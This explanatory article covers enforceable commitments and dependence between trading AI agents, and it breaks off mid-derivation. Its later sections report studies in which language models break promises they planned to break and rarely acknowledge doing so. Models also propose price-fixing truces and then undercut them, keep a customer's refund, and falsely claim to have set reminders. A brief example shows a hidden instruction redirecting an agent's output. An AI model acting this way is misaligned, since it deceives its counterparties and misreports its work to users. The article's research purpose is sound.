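# Enforceable commitments between autonomous AI agents and the problem of dependence

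## What is a commitment between AI agents, and what makes it enforceable?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as payments or bookings, with little or no human approval of each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. When agents with different principals trade, one usually has to pay or work before the other has done its part, so it needs a reason to expect that the other will. Contract law and game theory have long dealt with this problem among people and firms. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies interacting programs, took it up in the 1980s. The problem matters for today's agents because, as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) explains, instructions, policies and agreements set out what an agent must respect, but text alone cannot make it comply. The agent may make mistakes, be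 redirected by material it reads, or pursue other interests.

Suppose an online retailer wants 5,000 product descriptions in Portuguese by noon on Friday. Its purchasing agent finds a translation company's agent, and the two agree on a price of $400. If the retailer's agent pays first, the translation agent can keep the money and send nothing. If the translation agent delivers the files first, the retailer's agent can keep them and not pay.

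Careful wording can shift this risk from the seller to the buyer, but cannot remove it. In *Agreeing on Defeasible Commitments*, Letia and Groza rank five ways for a seller to phrase its side of a sale by how much risk the seller accepts. In the riskiest, the seller commits to deliver and only asks the buyer to commit to pay. In the middle, it commits to deliver if the buyer commits to pay. In the most cautious, it commits to nothing until the money has arrived.

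### The parts of a commitment

Much of the vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Munindar Singh, who writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p) in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999). The debtor, x, owes something to the creditor, y, and condition p discharges the commitment when p becomes true. The context group, G, is the marketplace, association or society whose norms apply and which hears disputes between the two. "Debtor" and "creditor" only give the direction of the commitment, and no money need be involved. The debtor is the committing party, and the creditor becomes the relying party once it acts on the expectation that the debtor will perform. The creditor need not be the one who benefits. For example, a shipper may commit to a merchant to deliver a parcel to the merchant's customer.

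Singh left time out of the 1999 formula for simplicity. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, build on his work and use six parts: a debtor owes a creditor an action, once a stated condition holds, within a time window, unless a release clause applies. For the translation job this gives:

- who owes: the translation company's agent
- to whom: the retailer's agent
- what: 5,000 descriptions in Portuguese
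- under which condition: the retailer's agent has paid $400
- by when: noon on Friday
- how released: the retailer's agent calls the job off

This version has no context group. That does little harm in a study of what chatbots promise their users, but it would leave agents that trade with strangers without a body to act on a breach.

A commitment changes state as events occur. In the course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2019) traces a buyer's commitment to pay if the seller supplies the goods. At first the commitment is active but conditional. When the goods arrive, it becomes "detached", meaning the buyer now owes payment unconditionally. The buyer satisfies the commitment by paying, whether before or after the goods arrive, and violates it only if the goods arrive and it never pays. Without a deadline, the seller can never point to a breach, because the buyer could still pay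 later.

Singh also lists six operations. The debtor can create a commitment, discharge it by bringing about the condition, or cancel it. The creditor or the context group can release the debtor. A new debtor can take over the duty (delegation), and the creditor can pass its claim to someone else (assignment). Cancelling and releasing both end the commitment without performance, but a debtor who cancels faces whatever consequences the group's rules set.

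### From intentions to relations

In the AI planning research of the 1970s, a commitment was a single agent's attachment to a course of action, and a good planner made few commitments so that it could keep its options open. When researchers turned to groups of agents in the 1980s, they still defined commitment in terms of mental states. A commitment between two agents became a set of joint intentions and mutual beliefs, where a mutual belief means that each agent believes something, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* reviews about twenty years of argument over this definition, in which he and the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi held that a commitment between agents is a social relation and cannot be reduced to any combination of mental states.

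The practical case for their view is that outsiders cannot check mental states. Singh points out in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that nobody can verify an agent's beliefs and intentions without access to its internal construction, and that even full access would not determine them uniquely under the theories then current. He was writing about agents that different vendors had built for different users, as with the retailer and the translation company. Outsiders can, however, check conduct under a shared convention. Raising a hand in an auction counts as a bid whatever the bidder had in mind, and pressing "submit" in an online shop authorises the charge.

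Mutual belief is also a poor foundation for a technical reason. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, two agents cannot establish mutual belief by exchanging them, because the sender of the last message never knows whether it arrived.

In ordinary business, a party's commitments need not match its intentions. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It is committed to each of the 120 passengers but cannot have the goal of boarding them all. If 20 stay away, everyone else gets a seat. If more than 100 turn up, the airline compensates those it leaves behind and is still better off on average. Conversely, a trustworthy friend who promised a lift to the airport and forgot has broken the promise, however good his intentions. Singh grants that a commitment is more likely to succeed when the debtor also has the matching goal.

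Even when commitments are public, both sides must read the record in the same way. In *Commitment Alignment*, Chopra calls two agents aligned if, whenever the creditor infers that a commitment holds, the debtor infers it too. Delayed messages, unequal information and incompatible interfaces can all break alignment. If the retailer's payment crosses with the translation agent's notice of cancellation, the retailer may conclude that it has bought a translation and the translation agent that the offer has lapsed. Chopra's rules for exchanging messages prevent such mismatches in his formal model, but they don't give the debtor a reason to perform.

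### Why a bare promise changes nothing

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a bargain in which each side does better by cheating. Each agent either cooperates (pays or delivers) or defects (withholds). The table lists the payoff to the retailer's agent first.

| | Translation agent delivers | Translation agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent pays | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Retailer's agent withholds payment | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

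Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 if the other side cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Both agents therefore defect and each gets 1, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. Acting one after the other does not help, because once the retailer's agent has paid, the translation agent gets 3 by keeping the money and only 2 by cooperating. The retailer's agent can foresee this, so it does not pay, which leaves it with 1 instead of 0.

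Suppose both agents first promise to cooperate. The promise changes none of the eight payoffs, so each agent still gets 1 more by defecting. The promise also doesn't reveal what an agent intends to do. If the other side believes it and cooperates, an agent gains 2 whether it means to cooperate (2 instead of 0) or to cheat (3 instead of 1), so it will make the same promise either way.

Economists call such messages cheap talk, meaning talk that does not directly affect payoffs. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that must give a new employee, Sally, a demanding or undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, so the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, the firm learns nothing from what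 she says. A statement is therefore informative if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. Farrell and Rabin's examples concern hidden facts, but the same condition applies to promises about future conduct. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma does not meet it, because a player who plans to defect also wants to be believed.

Experiments with people roughly fit this account. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with observation of a partner's previous move in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma. It found that observation was more effective in games whose structure gave players no reason to believe the messages. *Only the illusion of possible collusion?*, an experiment on competing firms with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, found that talk led participants to predict a rival's next move correctly only if they thought the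 rival shared their goal of a coordinated outcome.

People sometimes keep promises they could profitably break. *Lying, Integrity, and Cooperation* (Minkler and Miceli, 2002) models this with a modified prisoner's dilemma in which lying carries a moral penalty that differs from person to person. With enough integrity in the population, everyone promises to cooperate, and cooperation rises even though some always lie. This is consistent with the argument above, because someone who feels a broken promise as a loss greater than 1 no longer gets a payoff of 3 from breaking it. Whether language models behave as if lying carried any such penalty for them is an empirical question.

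### Preventing, penalising and compensating

If a promise does not itself change the parties' options or payoffs, something outside it has to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls mechanisms that can enforce commitments "commitment devices" and gives as examples escrow payments, legal contracts and assurance contracts (pledges that take effect only if enough others pledge too). It suggests that some devices for agents could simply connect them to arrangements people already use. Enforceability is different from credibility. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe the committing party will follow through, and such a belief can be mistaken. A commitment is enforceable when something outside the promise prevents a breach, penalises it or compensates for it.

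The payoffs show how these differ. We assume that the retailer's agent has already paid and that the payoffs are sums one side could transfer to the other.

| What stands behind the promise | Translation agent's payoff if it delivers | Its payoff if it keeps the money | Retailer's agent's payoff after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Prevention | 2 | not possible | no breach |
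| Penalty of 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Compensation of 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Compensation of 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Prevention removes the option of defecting. When the agents move in turn, only the last one to move must lose that option. If the translation agent has to deliver once it has the money, the retailer's agent will pay, because it gets 2 by paying and 1 by not paying. The framework of Ciliberto and colleagues is a form of prevention in which an agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that an operation it requests keeps to the agreed constraints before the system runs it.

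A penalty leaves an agent able to defect but makes defecting unattractive. Defecting is better by 1 here, so any penalty above 1 is enough if it is certain. If only half of breaches are detected, the penalty has to exceed 2, and an agent with no reputation, deposit or future business to lose may be impossible to penalize. The last column also matters, because a penalty that fails to deter leaves the retailer's agent with 0.

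The party that relied on a promise can be compensated with reliance damages, which put it where it would have been without the promise, or with expectation damages, which put it where it would have been if the promise had been kept. Without a deal the retailer's agent would have had 1, so reliance damages are 1, and they leave the translation agent indifferent between delivering and cheating. Expectation damages are 2 and make delivery the better choice, provided the retailer can collect them. According to Letia and Groza, common law usually grants expectation damages for breach instead of ordering performance, because contracts are mostly about profit and forced performance would needlessly harm the party in breach. The airline with 120 passengers likewise relies on being able to pay compensation instead of performing.

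Singh considers prevention, which he calls "regimentation", misguided as a general rule for agents that different parties own, because it takes away their autonomy. He thinks it suits a system that one engineer controls from end to end. He would instead let a debtor cancel at will and have the context group decide what follows. The group might require nothing more from a merchant that cancels and refunds because a tsunami has destroyed the factory, but might take away a merchant's right to trade on the marketplace if it cancels because it can now get a higher price. Singh's objection to controlling agents is weaker against a gate that examines only the operations they request, which is how *Proof-Carrying Contracts* can promise reliance without inspection of anyone's agent. Cases like the tsunami are a harder problem for prevention, because a rule that makes breach impossible has to settle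 in advance which failures are excusable, whereas a penalty or an award of damages can be decided once the facts are known.

### Two questions of control

A commitment that holds can still leave someone worse placed than before, which raises two questions about any way of enforcing one.

A relying party can become dependent on the other agent even when the commitment between them is enforceable. The translation agent may keep every promise it makes while the retailer rebuilds its Portuguese shop around that agent's file formats and glossary. When the contract comes up for renewal, the translation company can ask for much more than $400. Enforcing the old contract does not protect the retailer from the terms of the next one, which economists call the hold-up problem.

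Binding agents to each other can weaken people's control over them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use" because it makes an agent trustworthy but can also prevent recourse when the stakes are high, and it enables extortion and brinkmanship. Castelfranchi had a related worry about threats, and wanted no commitment to exist until the creditor had accepted it. Singh replied that a malicious debtor could do the harm anyway. How much control people keep also depends on the form of enforcement. If the retailer's staff discover on Wednesday that the product list is wrong, enforcement through damages lets them stop the job if the retailer pays. A mechanism that makes breach impossible will block their order just as it would block a fraud, unless somebody has written an exception into it.

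Singh argued in 1999 that the clauses for revoking a commitment are as important as the conditions for satisfying it. In an earlier version of his formula, each commitment carried a cancellation clause. A clause set to "false" made the commitment irrevocable, and one set to "true" let the debtor cancel at will. He found most of the interesting cases between these extremes, such as a commitment that the debtor may cancel only if it has also cancelled another. The retailer and the translation company could agree that either may withdraw until Wednesday evening for a fee of $50. Broadening such a clause makes it easier for people to step in but gives the other side less to rely on. If the clause is set to "true" and cancelling has no repercussions, the translation agent that has been paid is again choosing between 3 and 2.

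## When does relying on another agent become dependence?

A retailer that pays for translations in advance relies on the translation agent, because the payment is worthwhile only if the files arrive. If they don't, the retailer loses its money and some time, and then hires another translator. It becomes dependent once it has rebuilt its shop around that agent's work, because it then needs something that the translation company controls and has no acceptable alternative source for it.

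Reliance and dependence can each occur without the other. A retailer that knows of only one translator depends on that translator even before it orders anything. If the retailer can choose among twenty translators, it relies on the one it has paid but doesn't depend on any of them.

### Power and alternatives

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson treated power as a property of a relationship, since the same person may dominate one partner and give way to another. In his theory, A depends more on B the more A wants what B controls, and less the easier it is for A to get it elsewhere. An alternative reduces dependence less if it has drawbacks. For example, another job offer makes an employee less dependent on their current employer, but less so if the new job means a long commute.

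Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. He then equates it with B's dependence on A:

P<sub>AB</sub> = D<sub>BA</sub>

Suppose the retailer orders ten translations a year at $400 each, and a rival charges the same price. Switching to the rival would cost $6,000 for converting files and rebuilding pages, so the first year with the rival would cost $10,000 in total. A retailer that looks one year ahead will therefore stay with its present translator at any price below $1,000 a job. The translation company has the power to raise its price by almost $600 without losing the retailer, even if it has never tried to. Emerson argues that power is a potential of this kind, which becomes visible only when one side makes a demand that the other would rather refuse.

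Two parties that depend on each other equally still have power over each other. If the translation company has also trained all its staff on this one retailer's products, neither side has an advantage, but each can put heavy pressure on the other. Both would be much freer if they could easily end the relationship, though the balance between them would be the same.

The balance can also shift without either party doing anything to the other. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with, until a third moves in and befriends one of them. The befriended child now needs the first playmate less and gradually comes to dominate. Similarly, if the translation company signs several large new clients, the retailer loses bargaining power even though its contract hasn't changed.

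Emerson describes four ways a weaker party can restore the balance. It can care less about what the stronger party provides, find other sources, make itself more valuable to the stronger party, or join with others so that the stronger party loses its own alternatives. He distinguishes all four from making a demand less painful to meet. For example, a retailer that cuts its warehouse costs to afford a more expensive translation is still just as exposed to the next price rise.

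Emerson did not specify how desire and alternatives combine, so his theory predicts the direction of each effect but not its size. In the experiments he reports, people conformed more to a group when they had invested more in it and less when other groups accepted them. For trading agents, the theory is useful mainly because it draws attention to the alternatives. These need to be counted carefully, because ten translation agents that all run on one provider's language model are ten sources of translation that share a single source of the model.

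### Who needs whom

Computer scientists have built the same idea into software so that an agent can work out whom it needs. *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks* (Sichman, Conte and colleagues, 1994) uses a data structure called a dependence network, and *DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) describes how it works. Each agent records every other agent's goals, actions, resources and plans. For each of its own goals, it looks for a plan and checks whether it can carry out every step. If it cannot, it depends on the agents that can perform the missing steps.

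Sichman's example is a laboratory whose researchers need one another's skills. It gives rise to three kinds of dependence:

- **One-sided.** A specialist in multi-agent systems can write his paper but cannot typeset it. The telecommunications and signal-processing experts can, but they need nothing from him.
- **Reciprocal.** The telecommunications expert has to review a paper on signal processing, and the signal-processing expert has to review one on telecommunications. Each needs the other, but for a different goal, so they have reason to trade.
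- **Mutual.** A young researcher wants to produce the same paper as the multi-agent specialist. He can typeset but has no plan for writing it. Under the specialist's plan the two need each other for a single goal, so they have reason to cooperate.

Sichman's agents prefer partners in mutual dependence, because both want the same result and neither has to rely on the other to return a favour. In reciprocal dependence, the agent that receives help first may not return it. Most commerce, including the retailer's order, involves reciprocal dependence.

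Agents can also disagree about who needs whom. The young researcher has no plan, so the specialist can see that they depend on each other only by looking at his own. He may have to explain that plan before the researcher can understand his offer. Under the model, an agent therefore prefers partners who it believes already see the dependence.

Dependence networks have two limitations in a market. Sichman assumes that agents never deliberately give false information, but a seller has good reason to hide how few other customers it has. The model also counts the multi-agent specialist as dependent on every colleague who can typeset, while by Emerson's measure he depends little on any of them because he can turn to another. A network can show which agents control a needed step, but judging how much that matters also requires knowing the price and quality of the alternatives.

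### How an investment creates dependence

A buyer and seller may begin with plenty of alternatives and lose them by dealing with each other. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) describes how this happens when one side makes an investment that would lose value with another partner or in another use. Many bidders may compete for the first contract, but only a few are serious candidates at renewal. The investment can also be knowledge that one side picks up on the job, so the parties may become dependent without having decided to.

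One side can then use the other's sunk investment to force worse terms on it, which is called hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay the press's owner $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. Once the press is installed, the only other publisher who could use it there would pay at most $3,500. The first publisher can therefore claim that business is bad and push the price down towards $3,500, taking up to $2,000 a day from the owner. Without a second publisher, the owner's only alternative would be to move the press, which would then bring in $1,000 a day after running costs. The price could fall to about $2,500 before moving it became worthwhile.

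The press owner can also threaten the publisher. A newspaper that cannot quickly find another press will lose heavily if this one stops, so the press owner can fake a breakdown and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues suggest this is one reason newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not. Book publishers could wait, and they could use a press anywhere in the United States.

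Hold-up can prevent a deal altogether. Suppose a supplier agent can spend 60 on work that is worth 100 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. The two have not fixed a price, and they will split the value evenly once the work is done. By then the supplier cannot recover the 60, so they bargain over the full 100 and the supplier gets 50, a loss of 10. If it can foresee this, it does not start the work. The surplus of 40 is then lost, and the buyer gets nothing.

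| Arrangement | Supplier agent's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Investment, then an even split | -10 | 50 | 40 |
| Investment at a secured price of 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A price of 80, fixed and secured before the work begins, leaves each side with a gain of 20. Any price between 60 and 100 would make both better off, and 80 splits the gain equally. The price has to be secure because if the buyer can reopen it after the supplier agent has spent its 60, the two are back to bargaining over 100.

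An advance would not help unless it depended on the work. If the buyer pays 30 unconditionally at the start and the parties still bargain over the finished work, the supplier agent can keep the 30 and do nothing, or spend 60 to receive another 50. Doing nothing leaves it 10 better off.

The supplier agent could instead protect itself by making the work less specialised. Suppose a standard version also costs 60 but is worth 90 to this buyer and 40 to others. If the two split the difference of 50 evenly, the supplier agent is paid 65 and earns 5, while the buyer gains 25. The deal goes ahead, but it creates a total gain of 30 instead of 40. Williamson notes this trade-off between flexibility and performance, and Klein and colleagues expect firms that fear being "locked in" to make fewer specialised investments and to pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise want.

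Williamson thinks most people do what they say most of the time, without calculating whether it benefits them. He expects hold-up when something happens that the contract did not cover and the stakes are high. He counts more than 800 empirical tests of his theory by 2006 and describes them as broadly supportive, but they studied firms and the people in them. An AI agent might check at every step whether breaking a deal would benefit it, or it might never check, and that would change how often hold-up occurs among agents.

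Partners can also protect a relationship without an outsider. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes reciprocal acts that serve as safeguards, and its subtitle calls the things partners pledge "hostages". The buyer in the example might spend 30 on equipment that works only with the supplier agent's output, so it would have something to lose if the supplier agent left the arrangement. But the safeguard works by making both sides dependent, and it can keep them tied together after the arrangement has stopped being useful.

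### Trust, control and the enforcer

A relying party can also watch the other agent or intervene in its work. In *Trust and control*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) distinguish control meant to prevent mistakes and violations from control meant to limit the damage afterwards. An hourly progress report might keep the translation agent on schedule. Testing the first 200 descriptions on Wednesday would leave time to repair bad work before Friday.

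Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that control can produce trust as well as substitute for it where it is missing, because control can make the other party more willing or more effective. They argue that it can also make that party less reliable. Hourly reports, for example, might catch a misunderstanding early, or they might take up time that the agent needs for translating. Their argument is conceptual, so whether a given check improves a given AI agent's work would have to be tested.

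Choosing the right check requires some idea of why the other side might fail. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) treats trust as a set of beliefs and goals that includes a theory of the other party's mind, rather than just an estimate of how likely that party is to perform. The retailer's agent might put the chance of late files at one in ten because the translation agent is slow, or because it serves better-paying customers first. A penalty for lateness would help with the second problem but do little about the first. Singh's objection to mental-state accounts of commitment applies here too, because the retailer's agent can only infer the cause from the other agent's conduct and may get it wrong.

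Control and enforcement also add another party to rely on. Suppose the buyer secures the price of 80 by handing the money to a service that will release it when the work is done. The buyer can no longer force the price down, but once the supplier agent has spent its 60, the service can demand 25 for releasing the money. The supplier agent will pay, because 55 is better than nothing, and end up 5 worse off than if it had never started. If it expects such a demand, it will refuse the job, just as it would have refused to leave the price to bargaining with the buyer afterwards. The parties could have chosen among many services before the deal, but now one service holds the money. In Emerson's terms, that service has power over the supplier agent even if it is honest and never uses that power.

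Enforcement can still help. A service with many customers may have more to lose by cheating than a buyer in a single deal does, and a court may be able to order it to pay. But going to court takes time, and a party can exploit the delay. Klein and colleagues point out that the owner of the press could threaten to remove it, in breach of an enforceable contract, because even a short stoppage would cost the newspaper so much.

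Putting both sides under one owner doesn't remove the problem either. Klein and colleagues see an advantage in common ownership, because an owner can dismiss an employee who neglects a machine, whereas proving that an outside contractor neglected it may be expensive. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, reply that giving one party control takes it away from the other. They start from the premise that no contract can cover every eventuality. If a publisher and a printer have agreed on one print run and the publisher then wants another, whoever owns the press decides. Economists call this right to decide what the contract leaves open a residual right of control.

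In Grossman and Hart's model the parties can always renegotiate, so the extra print run goes ahead whenever it is worth more than it costs. But the owner of the press gets a larger share of the gain because it can refuse. Each side foresees this when deciding how much to invest beforehand, so the side without control invests less. If the retailer bought the translation company to escape hold-up, the company's manager might put less effort into improving the service, knowing that the retailer could claim the benefit.

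The retailer could promise to interfere only when both sides would gain. Williamson finds that no such promise enforces itself, partly because the owner controls the accounts and can shift profits by adjusting internal prices and charges. Such promises would hold only if a costless arbiter knew everything both sides knew. Grossman and Hart add that an owner cannot bind itself on matters that nobody could specify in advance. For software agents, these rights often belong to whoever runs the system in which the agents trade. If the retailer and the translation company use a marketplace whose operator can rewrite its refund rules overnight, both depend on how the operator uses that right.

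### A test for dependence

Three questions show how far an arrangement makes a party dependent, and on whom.

A relying party's exposure is the payments it could not recover if the other side failed now, plus the cost of switching. Exposure changes as the work proceeds. For example, a supplier agent that has done half of a specialised job without pay is more exposed than it was at the start.

**Who can change the terms?** Terms can change through formal amendments, changes to the software that carries out the agreement, and decisions on anything the agreement leaves open. A party with almost nothing outstanding can still be vulnerable if someone else can later raise the price or rewrite the rules.

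**What does leaving cost?** A party may owe a fee or forfeit a deposit if it leaves by choice, but not if it leaves because the other side failed. It also has to pay for a replacement, so the cost of leaving depends partly on the alternatives in Emerson's theory. If no replacement exists at any price, the party loses everything it would have gained from what the other side provided.

The table applies the questions to the retailer. It assumes that briefing a new translator costs $50 before the shop is rebuilt, that switching afterwards costs $6,000, and that the retailer may withdraw from the first order until Wednesday evening for a $50 fee.

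| Arrangement | Exposure | Who can change the terms | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order, paid in advance | $450 if the translation agent fails | Both companies together | $100 until Wednesday evening |
| First order, with a third party holding the money | $50 if the translation agent fails; $400 if the third party loses the money | Both companies together, and the third party if it can alter its own rules | $100 until Wednesday evening, plus any fee the third party charges |
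| Renewal after rebuilding the shop, with nothing prepaid | $6,000 if the translation agent fails | The translation company can name a new price | $6,000 |

In the first case, the retailer has a modest sum at stake with the translation agent and can easily replace the agent. Having a third party hold the money shifts most of the risk from the translation agent to the third party. At renewal, the retailer owes nothing and nobody has broken a promise, but the translation agent can charge it far more than a new customer would pay.

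No single figure marks the point at which reliance becomes dependence, because that point depends on which alternatives the principal would accept. A cost of $6,000 might be trivial for a large chain and ruinous for a small shop. The retailer's agent may also be a poor judge of this. If its task is to get each batch translated cheaply, it has no reason to count what the retailer will later pay for using a format that only one supplier can handle.

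## What holds an agent to its word when nothing else enforces it?

A retailer that pays the translation agent $400 in advance, with nothing to enforce the deal, has to hope that the agent is honest or wants more of the retailer's business. In Minkler and Miceli's model, a moral penalty for lying can make people keep their promises. Experiments from 2026 give little reason to assume that language models have such a penalty. They also show that some promises fail because the agent never had the means to keep them.

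### Promises an agent cannot keep

A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" often can't, because it does not run again until the user writes. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, a promise to act after the current turn when neither the agent's tools nor its runtime can carry out the action. The agent's configuration when it makes the promise determines whether the promise is empty, so a checker can find the fault in a single reply without waiting for the deadline.

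A promise can be empty because the agent will not be running when the promise comes due (a temporal failure) or because it has no tool for the action, as when an agent without email promises to email a summary (a capability failure). It can also be empty because someone else has to act and the agent cannot instruct them, as in "a colleague will call you back" (an agentive failure). Tang and colleagues also count two related faults. In a false action claim, the agent says it has set a reminder when it has not. In an unanchored promise, it promises a reminder and has a scheduler but never calls it.

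The benchmark has 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and memory across sessions. Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) answered every request in five setups. One setup had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock and a document search, and the other three each added a scheduler, a memory store or a ticket system for human staff to the basic tools. Each model played both a general assistant and a support agent for a fictional utility, with and without a paragraph stating what it could do between turns. GPT-6.1 Sol identified the promises in the 23,440 replies, and fixed rules then compared nearly all of those promises with the setup.

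The table gives the results for the general assistant without the extra paragraph. The first column counts replies with any of the faults. The other two give the share of the agent's own promises that were empty for the stated reason.

| Setup | Replies that fail | Promises empty because the agent won't be running | Promises empty because no tool does the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% | 54.8% | 43.9% |
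| Scheduler | 14.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% |
| Memory | 28.8% | 59.5% | 3.8% |
| Tickets | 23.7% | 27.1% | 28.9% |

Without tools, failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. Each added tool removed the failures it addressed and few others, so a model with a scheduler still promised emails it could not send. In the setup without tools, agentive failures made up 1.3% of the general assistant's promises and 27.3% of the support agent's. Even when models had the scheduler, they did not call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details.

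Tang and colleagues tested three remedies. They told the model the facts about its runtime, gave it a "capability card" with orders to call the right tool or decline, or ran the checker on each reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. Changes are in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failing replies, no tools | Failing replies, with scheduler | Wrongful refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
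| Facts about the runtime | -20.9 | -0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | -40.6 | -4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | -42.5 | -12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it only turns a bad promise into an honest statement and never adds the missing tool call.

GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies without tools and made no false action claims, mostly because it declined or asked a question. It also judged its own replies and ran under different settings from the smaller models. Human annotators disagreed with many of the checker's alarms, and counting every such disagreement as a false alarm lowers the 45.9% to 31.5%. The requests also invited promises. In chat logs from 2023–24, where few users asked for anything to happen later, the checker flagged 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, and a human check of a sample confirmed only one in seven of them.

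These were promises to users, but a trading agent can make the same mistake. If the translation agent has no scheduler and nothing else will start it on Friday, it can't keep a promise to deliver then, however honest its owner is.

### Promises an agent could have kept

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned nine models a public promise about their move in each of six one-shot games, then asked for their actual move. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could gain by breaking its promise, it did so 72.9% of the time if the group would not be harmed and 38.4% of the time if it would. Most models did not acknowledge the breach in their written reasoning. But the experimenters had chosen the promises and told the models to maximise their payout, so a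 model may have treated the promise as a detail of the puzzle.

A follow-up removes the first of these problems. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let groups of five agents plan in private, announce a move and then act, over ten rounds. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game:

- GPT-5.2: 15.3% to 96.7%
- Claude Opus 4.6: 0% to 61.9%
- Llama 4 Maverick: 10.2% to 98.6%

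In the games with the most broken promises, over 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan. That plan is text the model generated, so it may not reflect what caused the move.

One of the games resembles the retailer's problem. Five diners split a bill equally, and each gains by ordering the expensive dish, although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. Five copies of GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 each per round. But a high rate of broken promises can be harmless. Five copies of Llama broke their word as often as GPT-5.2, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, earning almost 3 each.

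Groups that mixed models did worse. Llama tended to act on what others announced, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated announcements as cheap talk. One Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62 each, and the gap did not close over ten rounds. This fails Chopra's condition that both sides must read a commitment in the same way, even though every message arrived. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both ordered the expensive dish throughout. By the fourth round they were announcing this truthfully, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. An agent can therefore gain a reputation for honesty without cooperating.

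*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) distinguishes cooperation from honesty in a game where agents contribute tokens. Grok cooperated in only 16% of cases but almost never deceived anyone. Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, about ten times the rate of any other model.

Models also break deals in longer simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 and, once the others had agreed, cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi K3 one.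 Breach rates can't be calculated from these counts without the number of truces each model joined. The truces were also price-fixing deals, so their collapse benefited the simulated customers.

### Why the cause of a breach matters

The retailer that gets no files on Friday can't tell from their absence what went wrong. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiations between agents, defines "agreement abandonment" by observable behavior. An agent abandons an agreement if it makes a public commitment specific enough to rely on and then acts differently without warning. Misunderstandings about what the commitment meant are classified separately. But abandonment, as defined, can still have several causes that need different remedies.

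The translation agent may have lacked the tool it needed to deliver, like a chatbot without a scheduler. The retailer can guard against this by checking the agent's tools beforehand. Or the agent may have had the tool and failed to call it, an error that testing and reminders can make rarer. Or a third party may have manipulated the agent, for instance by hiding an instruction in the product list that redirects the files to a competitor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that companies may want outside assurances before they adopt agents, because it is hard to make agents robust against such attacks.

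The agent may also have gained from breaking its word. In an earlier vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

The threat of losing future business directly addresses only this last cause. It cannot enable an agent to do what its tools do not allow, though it may give the agent's principal a reason to supply better tools or stronger defences.

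### When future business is enough

Suppose the retailer and the translation company expect to deal again, and each stops cooperating for good once the other cheats. After every round there is a chance δ of another. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent that always cooperates gets 2 in each round, and its expected total is

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, so its expected total is

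3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

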